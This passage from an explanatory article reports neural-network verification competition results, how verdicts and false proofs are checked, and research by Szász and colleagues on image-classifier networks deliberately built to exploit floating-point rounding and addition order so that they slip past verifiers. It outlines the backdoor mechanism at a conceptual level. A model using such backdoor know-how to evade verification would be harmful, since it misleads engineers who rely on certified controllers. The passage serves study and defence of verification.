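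α,β-CROWN won the main track. Across all 24 benchmarks, most of which concern images and other subjects, it decided 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, which only searches for counterexamples and computes symbolic bounds without splitting, still decided 1,551 (46%). For ACAS Xu, the time limit was 116 seconds per query, whereas some of the same queries took days in 2017.

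An extended track had six more benchmarks. Four of them exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, including one on cruise control and two that compare outputs of ACAS Xu networks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 600, so no other tool beat it on any of the six. Points are relative to the best tool, so a full score does not mean that α,β-CROWN decided every query.

#### Checking the verdicts

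The organisers run the network on every counterexample, but rounding can still cause disputes when the output is very close to the limit. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer refutes another tool's proof.

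Proofs are harder to check, and "unsat" means different things for different tools. SobolBox reports it when samples and an optimiser have found no violation, and its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. Tools that do attempt a proof can also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs.

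The count lists no incorrect results for Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. That is encouraging, but the competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the correct answer is known in advance. Two benchmarks help detect false proofs. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

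A better safeguard is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. Marabou can already produce certificates for some kinds of network, and the organisers hope to require them eventually.

### When the running program rounds

At x = 0.7, the two-unit controller's exact output is 1, but a program that evaluates the formula in double precision returns 0.9999999999999996. The program therefore violates the property "f(x) ≥ 1 for every x from 0.5 to 1", even though the function satisfies it. A small margin in Y allows for ordinary rounding errors like this one.

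A margin does not help against the networks that Szász and colleagues built to exploit rounding. The group started with a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In 32-bit arithmetic the result is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 cannot be represented exactly and rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. Other neurons use this difference to switch the network between correct and wrong answers. One such network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

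The outputs of other networks in the study depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. This order varies with the processor, the software library and the batch size. On a graphics processor, one of these networks was 0.11% accurate when it received one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images. A verifier that accounted for every possible execution would not have certified any image as robust. Every verifier tested missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Of the three backdoors that depend on the order of additions, all the verifiers detected the easiest, four detected the next, and none detected the hardest. The hardest did not activate in any of the eight environments the group tried, but a different order of additions would trigger it.

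Attackers build these networks deliberately, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything like them. The danger is greatest when engineers get a controller from a supplier they have no reason to trust.

An ONNX file does not specify the order of additions, so even a query with the type "float32" does not fully determine what the program computes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for the running program if the controller always uses the same order, precision and rounding, and the verifier follows that order and accounts for that rounding. These conditions are easier to meet for a small network on a simple processor than for a large one on a graphics card. Fixed-point arithmetic, which Teuber and colleagues used in their case studies, is another option because its rounding errors have a known limit.
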